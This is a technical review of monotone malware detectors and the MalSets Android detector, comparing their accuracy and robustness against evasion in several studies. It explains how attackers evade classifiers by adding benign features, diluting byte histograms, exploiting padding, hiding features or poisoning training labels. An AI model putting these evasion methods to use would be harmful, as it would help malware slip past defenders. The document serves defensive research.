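Grosse and colleagues' network has two outputs, z_b for benign and z_m for malware. If its weights were non-negative, adding a feature could not lower either output, but it would still lower the malware probability if it raised z_b more than z_m. Kouzemtchenko therefore used a single output neuron.

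Constraining only the last layer of such a network is not enough. Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer in practice, but they argue that it suffices for the last layer's weights and inputs to be non-negative. However, a non-negative input can still fall when a feature is added. For example, a hidden neuron that computes max(0, 1 − C) goes from 1 to 0 when the attacker adds feature C. Herzog and colleagues tested the last-layer constraint on the Android network, and an attacker with full knowledge still evaded the network every time.

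### What such a detector cannot learn

Kouzemtchenko illustrates this with a rule like those in older antivirus software, "A and B and not C means malware". Under this rule, a program with only A and B is malware, but one with all three is benign. A monotone detector must score the second program at least as high as the first, so it must either flag both, which causes a false alarm, or flag neither and miss the malware.

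If C is easy to add, the rule "A and B and not C" is unsafe anyway, because an attacker whose program has A and B can add C. If C is hard to add, the detector can still use its absence as a feature. For example, a valid signature from a well-known software company is evidence that a program is benign, and an attacker can remove one but can't easily obtain one. The defender can define a feature C′ that is 1 when the signature is missing, which turns the rule into "A and B and C′". Monotonicity therefore only prevents a detector from using evidence of harmlessness that an attacker could add.

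A monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any benign app that has every feature of the malicious one. How much this reduces accuracy depends on how often such overlaps occur in real programs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 features, Herzog and colleagues found such an overlap for 32% of malware. The figure falls to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% with every feature string, because a longer list is more likely to include a feature that the malware has and the benign app lacks.

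Networks with non-negative weights and the activation max(0, t) can represent only convex functions, as *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) notes. For yes-or-no features, this means that the presence of one feature can never reduce how much another adds to the score. Suppose that A and B are near-duplicates and that each adds 1 to the score on its own. Together they add at least 2, although a sensible detector would count them only once. Many overlapping features can therefore push a benign program over the threshold.

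A large enough monotone network can still make any monotone yes-or-no decision by using one neuron for each combination of features that is sufficient for a malware label, but there may be too many combinations for this to be practical. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) found that monotone networks can need far more neurons than unrestricted ones to approximate the same monotone function. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* proves that alternating between activations that level off in opposite directions removes the restriction to convex functions.

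### Early results

Kouzemtchenko constrained the weights of the DREBIN study's two-layer, 200-neuron network to be non-negative. The greedy attack had evaded the unconstrained network 96.7% of the time but never evaded the constrained one. Both networks missed 6.29% of malware, but the constrained network flagged 0.75% of benign apps, up from 0.21%. Distillation only hid the gradient, whereas non-negative weights prevent added features from lowering the score, so no evasive additions exist.

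A softer version, which penalised negative weights during training instead of forbidding them, did worse on every measure, possibly because a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one. A small penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect on the score.

Fleshman and colleagues tested the constraint on MalConv, which they trained on two million files. They attacked 1,000 malicious files by adding an unused section to each and using gradients to choose its bytes. After the attack, 95.4% of the files evaded ordinary MalConv and 0.6% evaded the constrained version. The 4.6% that ordinary MalConv still caught are not evidence of robustness, because their malware probability had rounded to exactly 1, which left the attack without a usable gradient.

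The remaining 0.6% should have been impossible. Fleshman and colleagues traced these evasions to the symbol that pads short files. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to count padding as weak evidence of malware. Although the attacker only added bytes to the file, the new section replaced some of the padding and so removed that evidence from the network's input. Random bytes worked just as well. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding's learned vector at zero, but report no test of this.

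They expect the defence to work against code inserted between functions too, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The insertion can shift later bytes into different 500-byte windows, and those windows may no longer contain the patterns that originally triggered the network.

They also tested a linear detector based on the million most common six-byte sequences in the training files. Adding the 41 sequences that counted most strongly towards benign always evaded the ordinary version, but this attack never worked on the version with non-negative weights. On two public collections of email, adding four and seven words respectively always evaded ordinary spam filters. Non-negative weights stopped the attack but reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 93.6% on one collection and from 96.5% to 82.6% on the other.

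### Choosing features that an attacker can only raise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined the features more closely in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They used 1.1 million Windows programs and about 200,000 features, including records of what each program did in an isolated environment. For each group, they asked whether an attacker could easily change its features from 0 to 1, from 1 to 0, or both ways.

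Incer and colleagues dropped groups of features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and redesigned others. An attacker can replace one packer (a tool that compresses or disguises a program) with another, which turns one feature off and another on. They therefore merged the packer features into one that is 1 if the program uses any packer. They also merged two ways of importing the same library, and replaced counts of file operations with yes-or-no features for whether the program performs at least 1, 2, 4, 8 operations and so on. About 100,000 features remained.

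Incer and colleagues then trained monotonically constrained decision trees on past data and tested them on later data, using five different cutoff dates. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector with all the features. This drop, which they call the "cost of security", averaged about 13 percentage points and ranged from 8 to 20 points across the dates.

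The monotone detector also used only half the features, and Incer and colleagues report no ordinary detector trained on that reduced set, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the monotonicity constraint. The combined figure is still the relevant one for a defender, because a monotone detector with unsafe features would have no guarantee.

Monotonicity can also help detectors that watch a program as it runs. *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) presents networks whose malware score cannot fall as the program's activity log grows. The paper measures performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. On complete logs, the monotone networks reached between 98.7% and 99.4%, compared with 99.9998% for an ordinary network.

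But a detector that can stop a program at any moment must be judged by the highest score the program reaches. In a test on 1,000 logs, the ordinary network's AUC by this measure fell to 51.1%, little better than chance. The monotone networks kept their original AUC because their scores are always highest at the end.

### Why the reported costs differ

Herzog and colleagues tested three monotone detectors on the same 10,000 Android features, which makes the detectors' drawbacks easier to compare. They trained on apps from 2021 and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 newly labelled apps added each month. The last three rows of the table show their results.

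| Study | Detector | Measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kouzemtchenko | Android network | Benign apps flagged | 0.21% | 0.75% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | MalConv | Malware detected | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Six-byte sequences | Malware detected | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Incer and colleagues | Decision trees | Malware detected at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |
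| Herzog and colleagues | Linear | F1 score | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Herzog and colleagues | Decision trees | F1 score | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Herzog and colleagues | Android network | F1 score | 37.5 | 13.1 |

Some of the variation in performance loss comes from the measures used. Kouzemtchenko's monotone network missed no more malware than the ordinary one, so all of its additional errors were false alarms. Fleshman and colleagues found that the share of flagged files that were malicious hardly changed, and the loss came almost entirely from missed malware. The F1 scores reflect both kinds of error.

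The measures don't fully explain the difference in results, however. Kouzemtchenko and Herzog and colleagues constrained the same kind of network, but it lost little in Kouzemtchenko's study and almost two-thirds of its F1 score in the other. Kouzemtchenko used the full DREBIN vocabulary, while Herzog and colleagues used 10,000 features, so fewer malicious apps in Kouzemtchenko's study would have shared all their features with a benign one. This explains only part of the difference, because raising the number of features to 100,000 improved the monotone network's F1 score only from 13.1 to 16.7. Herzog and colleagues also tested on apps up to three years newer than the original training data, which was much harder even for the ordinary detectors.

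Poor training probably contributed too. A network with non-negative weights can reproduce any linear detector with non-negative weights, but here it scored 13.1 and the linear one 23.6. Both detectors are monotone, so monotonicity cannot explain that gap, and no single figure here measures how much monotonicity itself lowers the score.

### Running two detectors together

Incer and colleagues also combined their two detectors, flagging a program if either one did. Adding features can't lower the monotone detector's score, so an attacker can't use additions to hide malware that it already flags. The ordinary detector catches malware that the monotone one misses, at least until an attacker targets it. Because false alarms from the two add up, each needs a stricter threshold.

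Over the five dates, the combination caught an average of 75.2% of malware, roughly as much as the ordinary detector alone, with about 1% false alarms. The guarantee covered 56.0% of malware, compared with 61.9% for the monotone detector at its usual threshold. The combination therefore lowers guaranteed detection by about six percentage points but restores the ordinary detector's performance when there is no attack.

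In late 2018, Microsoft added monotone models to its antivirus service alongside the existing ones. It reports that they detect less malware overall, but that one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model blocks. Microsoft combines its models' outputs using a further trained model. This may not preserve the guarantee, because a low score from an ordinary model could outweigh a monotone model's detection. That could not happen if the service flagged a file whenever at least one model did.

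A monotone classifier's score can still fall when an attacker deletes material. In tests on malicious PDFs, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers had stronger guarantees against insertions, but networks trained to resist both insertions and deletions held up better against unrestricted attackers.

### From feature vectors to programs

The proof for feature vectors assumes that adding something to a program never lowers a feature. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, make this assumption explicit. They start from the set of changes that an attacker can make to programs, and write P ≤ P′ if some series of these changes turns program P into P′. A detector with features φ and score f is robust if, whenever P ≤ P′,

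f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

In other words, the attacker can never turn a malware label into a benign one.

The score cannot fall under any permitted change if the features and the detector are both monotone. Monotone features satisfy φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) whenever P ≤ P′, so every permitted change leaves each feature the same or higher, and a monotone detector then gives the same score or a higher one. This also holds for side-effect features, provided that the side effects only raise features. In that case, an attacker who transplants code without knowing exactly what else it adds still can't lower the score.

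Gimenez and colleagues also state a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. Their proof assumes that a robust detector's score never falls when the attacker changes a program, which the definition of robustness doesn't require. Suppose that the threshold τ is 0.5 and that the only possible addition lowers a program's score from 0.9 to 0.6. The detector flags the program either way, so it is robust even though its score falls. For the same reason, Herzog and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this work as proof that a monotone score is necessary for robustness.

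The formula in the proposition is still technically correct despite the mistake, but only because it holds for every detector, robust or not. We can treat any detector's score as a new feature and add a final step that returns it unchanged, which is monotone. A detector is robust if the new feature never falls when the attacker edits the program, and the faulty step was supposed to prove this.

The argument works if it uses the detector's yes-or-no decision instead of its score. Let d(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 if it does not. Robustness means that no permitted change can turn d from 1 to 0, so P ≤ P′ implies d(P) ≤ d(P′). The decision is therefore a monotone feature, and the rule "flag the program if d is 1" is a monotone classifier. This classifier makes the same decisions as the original detector but lacks the graded score that analysts might use to rank files.

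A graded version assigns each program the lowest score that the attacker could reach from it. An edit never adds to the programs the attacker can reach, so it can't lower this worst-case score. If the original detector is robust, the worst-case score leads to the same decisions. Computing it would require a perfect search over everything the attacker could do.

The repaired converse shows that defenders lose nothing in principle by considering only monotone classifiers on monotone features. If that approach performs badly, the problem is the choice of features or the training. The converse doesn't help defenders find good features, because the feature it supplies is the decision of a robust detector they must already have.

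### When adding bytes lowers a feature

Many standard features are not monotone. EMBER's features for Windows programs include byte histograms, which record the proportion of a file's bytes that have each value. If 100 of a malicious file's 1,000 bytes have a value that is common in malware, the feature for that value is 0.10. An attacker can lower it to 100/2,000, or 0.05, by appending 1,000 bytes with other values.

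Suppose a detector's score is ten times this feature, and it flags files scoring 0.8 or more. The detector is monotone because a higher proportion always gives a higher score. But the attack lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5, so the file evades detection. The guarantee fails at feature extraction, where the attack's change to the program lowers the feature's value.

An attacker can dilute an average or percentage by appending content, but a count of 100 would stay at 100 however much was appended. However, counts tend to grow with file size, so large benign programs could look suspicious.

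Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that they considered hard for an attacker to lower without the source code, including the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports. They compared these with EMBER's features, training on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs. The test malware came from other families. They then ran eight published attacks on 200 detected malware samples, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack.

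The paper defines robustness as the share of decisions that at least one attack evaded, but it describes the detector with 0% robustness as the one that every attack defeated. The figures must therefore be the share of decisions that no attack evaded, which is how this table presents them.

| Detector | AUC, chosen features | Not evaded | AUC, EMBER features | Not evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
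| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

On EMBER's features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. The constraint gives no guarantee when feature values can decrease, and it also stops the network from using evidence that might have kept the score high. For boosted trees, the difference is three files out of 200, too small to mean much.

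On the 40 chosen features, both monotone detectors resisted every attack, as the theory predicts. The ordinary network did too, with a far better AUC, and the random forest came close, at 98.5%. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise. That is reasonable against these eight attacks, but a longer or better search could lower the measured 98.5%. The monotone detectors' 100% would hold against any search, as long as the attacker can't lower the features.

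The low AUCs of 69.0% and 76.2% suggest that a feature can be hard to lower and still be of little use to a monotone detector. If benign programs usually import more functions than malware does, a high count is evidence that a program is benign, and a monotone detector cannot use that evidence. This would explain the large gap between the monotone and ordinary detectors on the same 40 features, but the paper doesn't test it.

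### Learning safe combinations of features

Choosing features by hand requires an expert for every new kind of file. Gimenez and colleagues therefore propose ERDALT, a network that uses examples of attacks to learn which combinations of features are safe.

Suppose an attacker can replace a call to one function with a call to an equivalent one. A program that calls the first function three times and the second once has the counts (3, 1). After two replacements the counts are (1, 3), so the first count has fallen. But their sum is still 4, so a monotone detector could safely use the sum as a feature.

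ERDALT looks for such combinations with a linear layer L, placed before a monotone network. For each known attack, it records the change in the feature vector, δ, which is (−1, +1) for a single replacement. Training penalises the layer whenever any entry of L(δ) is negative. If the attacker makes n edits with changes δ₁ to δₙ, linearity gives

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ).

If no term on the right has a negative entry, none of the combined features can fall, so the score of the monotone network that uses them cannot fall either.

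This argument requires the defender to know every possible δ in advance and training to eliminate the negative values completely. Each kind of edit must therefore change the features by the same amounts in every program. Counts meet this condition, but the change in a proportion depends on its starting value. Doubling a file's length with other bytes lowers a proportion of 10% by 5 percentage points and one of 40% by 20. Yes-or-no features can also fail the condition. If a program already uses both functions, replacing all its calls to the first changes (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the sum falls from 2 to 1.

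Gimenez and colleagues compared ERDALT with adversarial training and a simpler method that discards every feature whose value fell in any of the known attacks. They gave each defence 1,033 altered programs to learn from. All the results below use EMBER's features.

| Defence | Detector | AUC | Not evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone constraint only | Neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
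| Linear layer only | Neural network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (both) | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Discarding features that fell | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

ERDALT improved on the unprotected network in both respects, and most of the gain came from the linear layer. The monotone constraint made results worse on its own but improved them when applied after the linear layer, which fits the theory that the constraint needs features whose values don't decrease.

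The random forest did better than ERDALT with a much simpler change. Once the features whose values had fallen in known attacks were removed, it had a higher AUC and no attack succeeded. Its robustness isn't guaranteed, because it isn't monotone. Still, the result suggests that removing fragile features improved robustness more in these tests than the form of the detector did.

ERDALT keeps many of the byte and text features that the simpler method discards, because it can combine them into values that the known attacks don't lower. Gimenez and colleagues see this as an advantage, but these features include the proportions for which the argument fails. A combination that is safe for the 1,033 examples may not be safe for a file with different contents. The paper names only one attack package, so the tests probably used the same kinds of edit as the training examples and give little evidence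 of how ERDALT handles unfamiliar ones.

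## MalSets: an Android detector that keeps malicious evidence when features are added

Monotone detectors withstand added features, but the ones described so far scored much lower than ordinary detectors on recent Android apps. In November 2026, Herzog and colleagues presented MalSets, a monotone detector that does about as well as the 2016 Android network on unaltered apps. They changed how the detector combines evidence from an app's features instead of making every weight non-negative.

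### Sums and maxima

The 2016 network starts by multiplying the feature vector by a table of weights, which has one column of 200 numbers for each feature. Because every entry of the vector is 0 or 1, the result is the sum of the columns for the features that the app has:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

where each wⱼ is a column. Herzog and colleagues call the 200 positions channels. A linear detector does the same with a single channel. When they rewrote trained networks as explicit sums over sets of features, the results were identical.

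Benign features can cancel malicious evidence in a sum. Suppose a malicious app has features 1 and 2, the attacker adds feature 3, and there are only two channels.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 3 (added) | −4 | 2 |
| Sum, before and after | 4 → 0 | 1 → 3 |
| Maximum, before and after | 3 → 3 | 1 → 2 |

The added feature wipes out the sum in channel 1, but it cannot lower the maximum, which still comes from feature 1.

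The maximum alone is not enough, because the detector still has to turn the channels into a score. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two channel values, and suppose the detector flags apps that score 0 or more.

| Channels | Final stage | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | c₁ − 2c₂ | 2 | −6 |
| Maximum | c₁ − 2c₂ | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | c₁ + 0.5c₂ − 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Maximum | c₁ + 0.5c₂ − 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

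In the second row, the attacker evades detection by raising channel 2, which counts towards benign. Only the last row combines channels that cannot decrease with a final stage in which raising a channel never moves the result towards benign.

Herzog and colleagues observed both effects in trained networks. Under a full-knowledge attack on the 2016 network, the channels that point to malware were active 13% of the time, down from 28%, while those that point to benign software were active 29% of the time, up from 18%. In a version that used the maximum, the activity of the malware channels did not change, but that of the benign channels rose from 63% to 71%, and the attack still succeeded.

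### From strings to a score

MalSets starts from the text of each feature, such as the name of a permission or a web address, and computes the score in four steps:

1. A text encoder, a model that converts text into numbers, turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network turns each list into 200 channel values, none of them negative.
3. For each channel, the detector keeps the highest value among the app's features.
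4. The final stage multiplies the 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds a constant.

If S is the app's set of strings and φⱼ(s) is the value of string s in channel j after the first two steps, the score is

f(S) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ × max φⱼ(s), with every wⱼ ≥ 0,

where each maximum runs over the strings s in S.

The encoder and the small network can contain negative weights because they process each string separately, so adding a string doesn't change the values of the existing ones. When an attacker adds strings, each channel becomes the larger of its old value and the highest value among the new strings, so it cannot fall. The non-negative networks described earlier also needed non-negative weights in their first layer, because that layer combines the features.

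Taking a maximum over a set comes from *PointNet* (2016), which recognises three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) compares it with Deep Sets, a design with similar components that takes a sum instead of a maximum. The few points that supply the maxima determine PointNet's output. In MalSets, at most 200 strings supply the maxima, and Herzog and colleagues call them witnesses. For the typical malicious app in their tests, 67% of the candidate code fragments replaced no witness and left the score unchanged.

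The maximum also fits multiple-instance learning, in which a collection is positive if at least one of its items is positive. A 2008 spam filter applied this idea to good-word attacks by dividing each message into segments, but added words could still dilute the segment that contained them. MalSets avoids this dilution because each item is a single string.

With this final stage, a feature never adds more to the score when other features are present, and it may add less. Near-duplicate features therefore don't inflate the score, although they can in other monotone networks. But the detector also can't score a suspicious combination of features higher than the sum of their individual scores. This limit seems to matter little here, since three more flexible monotone final stages had F1 scores between 36.4 and 38.5, compared with 38.4 for the simple one.

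### Strings that appear after training

A detector with a fixed vocabulary ignores any string outside it. In Herzog and colleagues' test period, that includes the 85% of distinct strings that never occurred in the training year. A text encoder can process these strings and place them near similar ones that the detector has learned about.

The 85% figure overstates how much changes for a typical app, because it gives a string found in one app the same weight as one found in thousands. The usual vocabulary of 10,000 features covers a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period. Most of the lost coverage therefore comes from using such a short vocabulary.

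### The Hypercube test

The evaluation used Hypercube, a collection that Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) designed in *Beyond the TESSERACT* to avoid common flaws in Android datasets. All its apps come from Google Play and are labeled with their upload dates. An app counts as malware if at least two antivirus engines flag it, and about 10% of the apps are malicious. The extended version has 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024.

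These choices make the task harder but more realistic. When Chow and colleagues took benign apps and malware from different markets, the 2016 network reached an F1 score of 90.4. After they swapped the markets in the test data, it scored 6.7, because it had learned to recognise where apps came from. The same network's average F1 score also dropped from 61 to 44 when the data contained 10% malware instead of 42%.

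Herzog and colleagues trained every detector on apps from 2021. Each month from January 2022, they ran each detector on the new apps, then updated it with the correct labels for 400 of them, usually those with its least confident predictions. They used the first six months for tuning and averaged the results for the remaining 30 months, July 2022 to December 2024, over five training runs.

They compared MalSets with twelve existing detectors, all using the same 10,000 features. The attackers could transplant up to 100 code fragments into each malicious app, from a pool of 33,280. There were five kinds of attack:

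- Blind random draws any fragments from the pool.
- Informed random draws only fragments that add a feature the detector uses.
- EvadeDroid draws at random but keeps a fragment only if the score falls.
- AdvDroidZero uses the detector's responses to guide its choices.
- The full-knowledge attack, from Pierazzi and colleagues, adds the fragment that lowers the score most.

The table shows the F1 score without an attack and the percentage of detected malware that the detector classified as benign after each attack, averaged over the test months. RAMDA is a neural network built to resist such attacks, and DRMD is a detector trained by reinforcement learning.

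| Detector | F1 | Blind random | Informed random | EvadeDroid | AdvDroidZero | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 66.8 | 97.0 | 100 | 78.4 | 100 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 67.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 90.0 | 100 |
| 2016 network | 37.5 | 49.5 | 76.8 | 99.4 | 30.2 | 100 |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 12.2 | 15.3 | 36.5 | 15.3 | 64.4 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 49.2 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 46.3 | 100 |
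| MalSets, unrestricted final stage | 48.1 | 46.9 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 31.7 | 96.5 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even blind random additions often evaded most detectors, whereas random imports and random bytes had little effect in earlier studies. This is probably because the fragments added here all come from benign apps, so a random choice already favours benign features.

MalSets has the highest F1 score of the five monotone detectors in the main comparison, 14.5 points above the next best. The abstract also claims state-of-the-art performance, which is true under attack but not on unaltered apps, where DRMD scored 5.2 points higher. MalSets leads the 2016 network by only 0.9 points, less than the typical variation between training runs.

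Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, give another reason not to rely on small differences. They used the same 67,953 training apps, the same 157,012 later apps and the same number of monthly labels as the MalSets comparison, but trained some detectors with different settings. RAMDA scored 41.5 in their study, 5.2 points more than in the MalSets comparison, and the 2016 network scored 38.5, which would put it level with MalSets. Every detector they tested lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month. MalSets resists added features, but it also loses 0.8 points a month.

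### When altered malware enters the training data

In another experiment, the full-knowledge attacker altered malware from January 2022 onwards, and the 400 apps that analysts labelled each month could include altered ones. This let detectors without a guarantee learn from the attack. The evasion rate against the unrestricted version of MalSets fell from 96.5% to 24.5%. That version had an F1 score of 36.7, while the F1 score of MalSets stayed at 38.4.

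MalSets therefore has only a small advantage when analysts regularly see and label altered malware, and the unrestricted version does almost 10 points better when there is no attack. But the unrestricted version depends on the defender finding the altered apps. When the attacker kept adding fragments until that version misclassified the app with too much confidence for the app to be selected for labelling, its F1 score fell to 30.3, while MalSets was unaffected.

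The paper lists the false-alarm rate as a measure but never reports it, and the rate can't be determined from the F1 score alone. If 9.5% of apps are malicious, an F1 score of 38.4 could mean catching 24% of malware with no false alarms, or catching all of it while flagging about a third of benign apps. An operator would need to know where MalSets falls in this range.

The paper reports computing requirements only for the attack. Choosing a fragment takes about a million operations per step against MalSets, compared with a billion against the 2016 network. The paper does not report how long MalSets takes to classify an app. The MalSets encoder must process every string it has not seen before. The median app has 199 strings, but one has 36,265.

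### What each part contributes

Herzog and colleagues also tested versions of the detector that each changed one part of the design. In the table, "separate entry" means that the detector learns about each string independently, without using its text. The last column is the evasion rate under the full-knowledge attack.

| Channels | Input | Strings used | Final stage | F1 | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
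| Sum | Separate entry | 10,000 | Unrestricted | 40.9 | 99.9% |
| Maximum | Separate entry | 10,000 | Unrestricted | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| Maximum | Text | 10,000 | Unrestricted | 42.9 | 97.1% |
| Maximum | Text | All | Unrestricted | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Maximum | Separate entry | 10,000 | Monotone | 36.9 | 0% |
| Maximum | Text | 10,000 | Monotone | 35.0 | 0% |
| Maximum | Separate entry | 100,000 | Monotone | 40.5 | 0% |
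| Maximum | Text | 100,000 | Monotone | 38.6 | 0% |
| Maximum (MalSets) | Text | All | Monotone | 38.4 | 0% |
| Sum | Text | All | Monotone | 36.3 | 0% |

A version with no text encoder and a fixed list of 100,000 strings has the best monotone F1 score, 40.5. The paper compares MalSets only with the version that uses a text encoder on the same list, which scored 38.6, and calls the two similar. On this evidence, using more strings helps a monotone detector, but encoding their text does not raise F1. MalSets's confidence estimates are more reliable than those of either version, meaning it is better at ranking its likely mistakes as uncertain.

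The encoder dates from 2024, so it could have learned about strings from the test period. This doesn't explain the unrestricted version's high score, because three alternatives that predate the data scored between 48.1 and 49.1 at their best settings. The highest of these scores came from a method that only hashes short sequences of characters.

The last row of the table shows that MalSets is robust even without the maximum. Its channel values are never negative, so added features cannot lower a sum either. The maximum contributes 2.1 points of F1, probably because it counts overlapping evidence only once.

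With a sum and this final stage, each string adds a fixed, non-negative amount to the score. The detector in the last row is therefore a linear detector with non-negative weights. It scored 36.3, while the ordinary detector of this kind scored 23.6 with 10,000 features and 20.4 with 100,000. Both have the same mathematical form, so the gap must come from how they learn their weights and which strings they can use. Training settings alone can make a large difference, since MalSets scored 76.9 in the tuning months with its own settings and 65.8 with those of the 2016 network.

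The monotone final stage still lowers MalSets' F1 from 48.1 to 38.4, a loss of 9.7 points or 20%. Non-negative weights lower the linear DREBIN detector's F1 by 6.9 points, or 23%. MalSets scores far higher than DREBIN under these restrictions mainly because its unrestricted version has a much higher F1 to begin with.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The claim that no attack evades MalSets is correct for attacks that only add features, but the experiments add little to the proof. They tested recorded features instead of rebuilt apps, so each attack made exactly the change the proof covers, and any successful evasion would have meant a programming error.

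The guarantee holds for a real app only if the extraction tool still reports every original string after the edit. If the tool kept only a fixed number of strings per app, added strings could displace original ones and violate this condition. The guarantee also applies only to a single month's model. An update can change the weights, so MalSets may miss an app next month that it flags today.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who hides an existing feature. In the example with two channels, hiding feature 1 lowers the maxima from (3, 1) to (1, 1) and the monotone score from 0.5 to −1.5. Similarly, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) found that attacks on networks for three-dimensional shapes succeed when they target the points that supply the maxima, although these networks had seemed robust to small corruptions.

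Because MalSets is monotonic, removing a feature can never raise its score, but removal can still lower it. Herzog and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they state that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features. A string that is common in benign apps may still be a witness, meaning that it supplies the maximum in some channel. Removal is certain not to help an attacker only when the removed strings are not witnesses.

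The paper excludes feature removal and obfuscation, though it calls them feasible. It later describes removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. The results of Scano and colleagues support the view that such attacks are feasible. Their attack hides existing features as well as adding new ones, and it left most apps working. With at most 40 queries per app, it evaded the tested detectors for between 85% and 100% of apps. They did not test MalSets or report how well hiding features works on its own, so it is unclear how much protection MalSets would lose.

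Monotonicity doesn't protect the training data either. Herzog and colleagues warn, but do not test, that an attacker could add features typical of malware to benign apps. If analysts correctly label those apps benign, the detector may learn to give the features less weight. MalSets may be particularly exposed to this attack because each monthly update uses only the 400 newly labelled apps. An attacker who can make apps look uncertain also has some influence over which ones analysts label.
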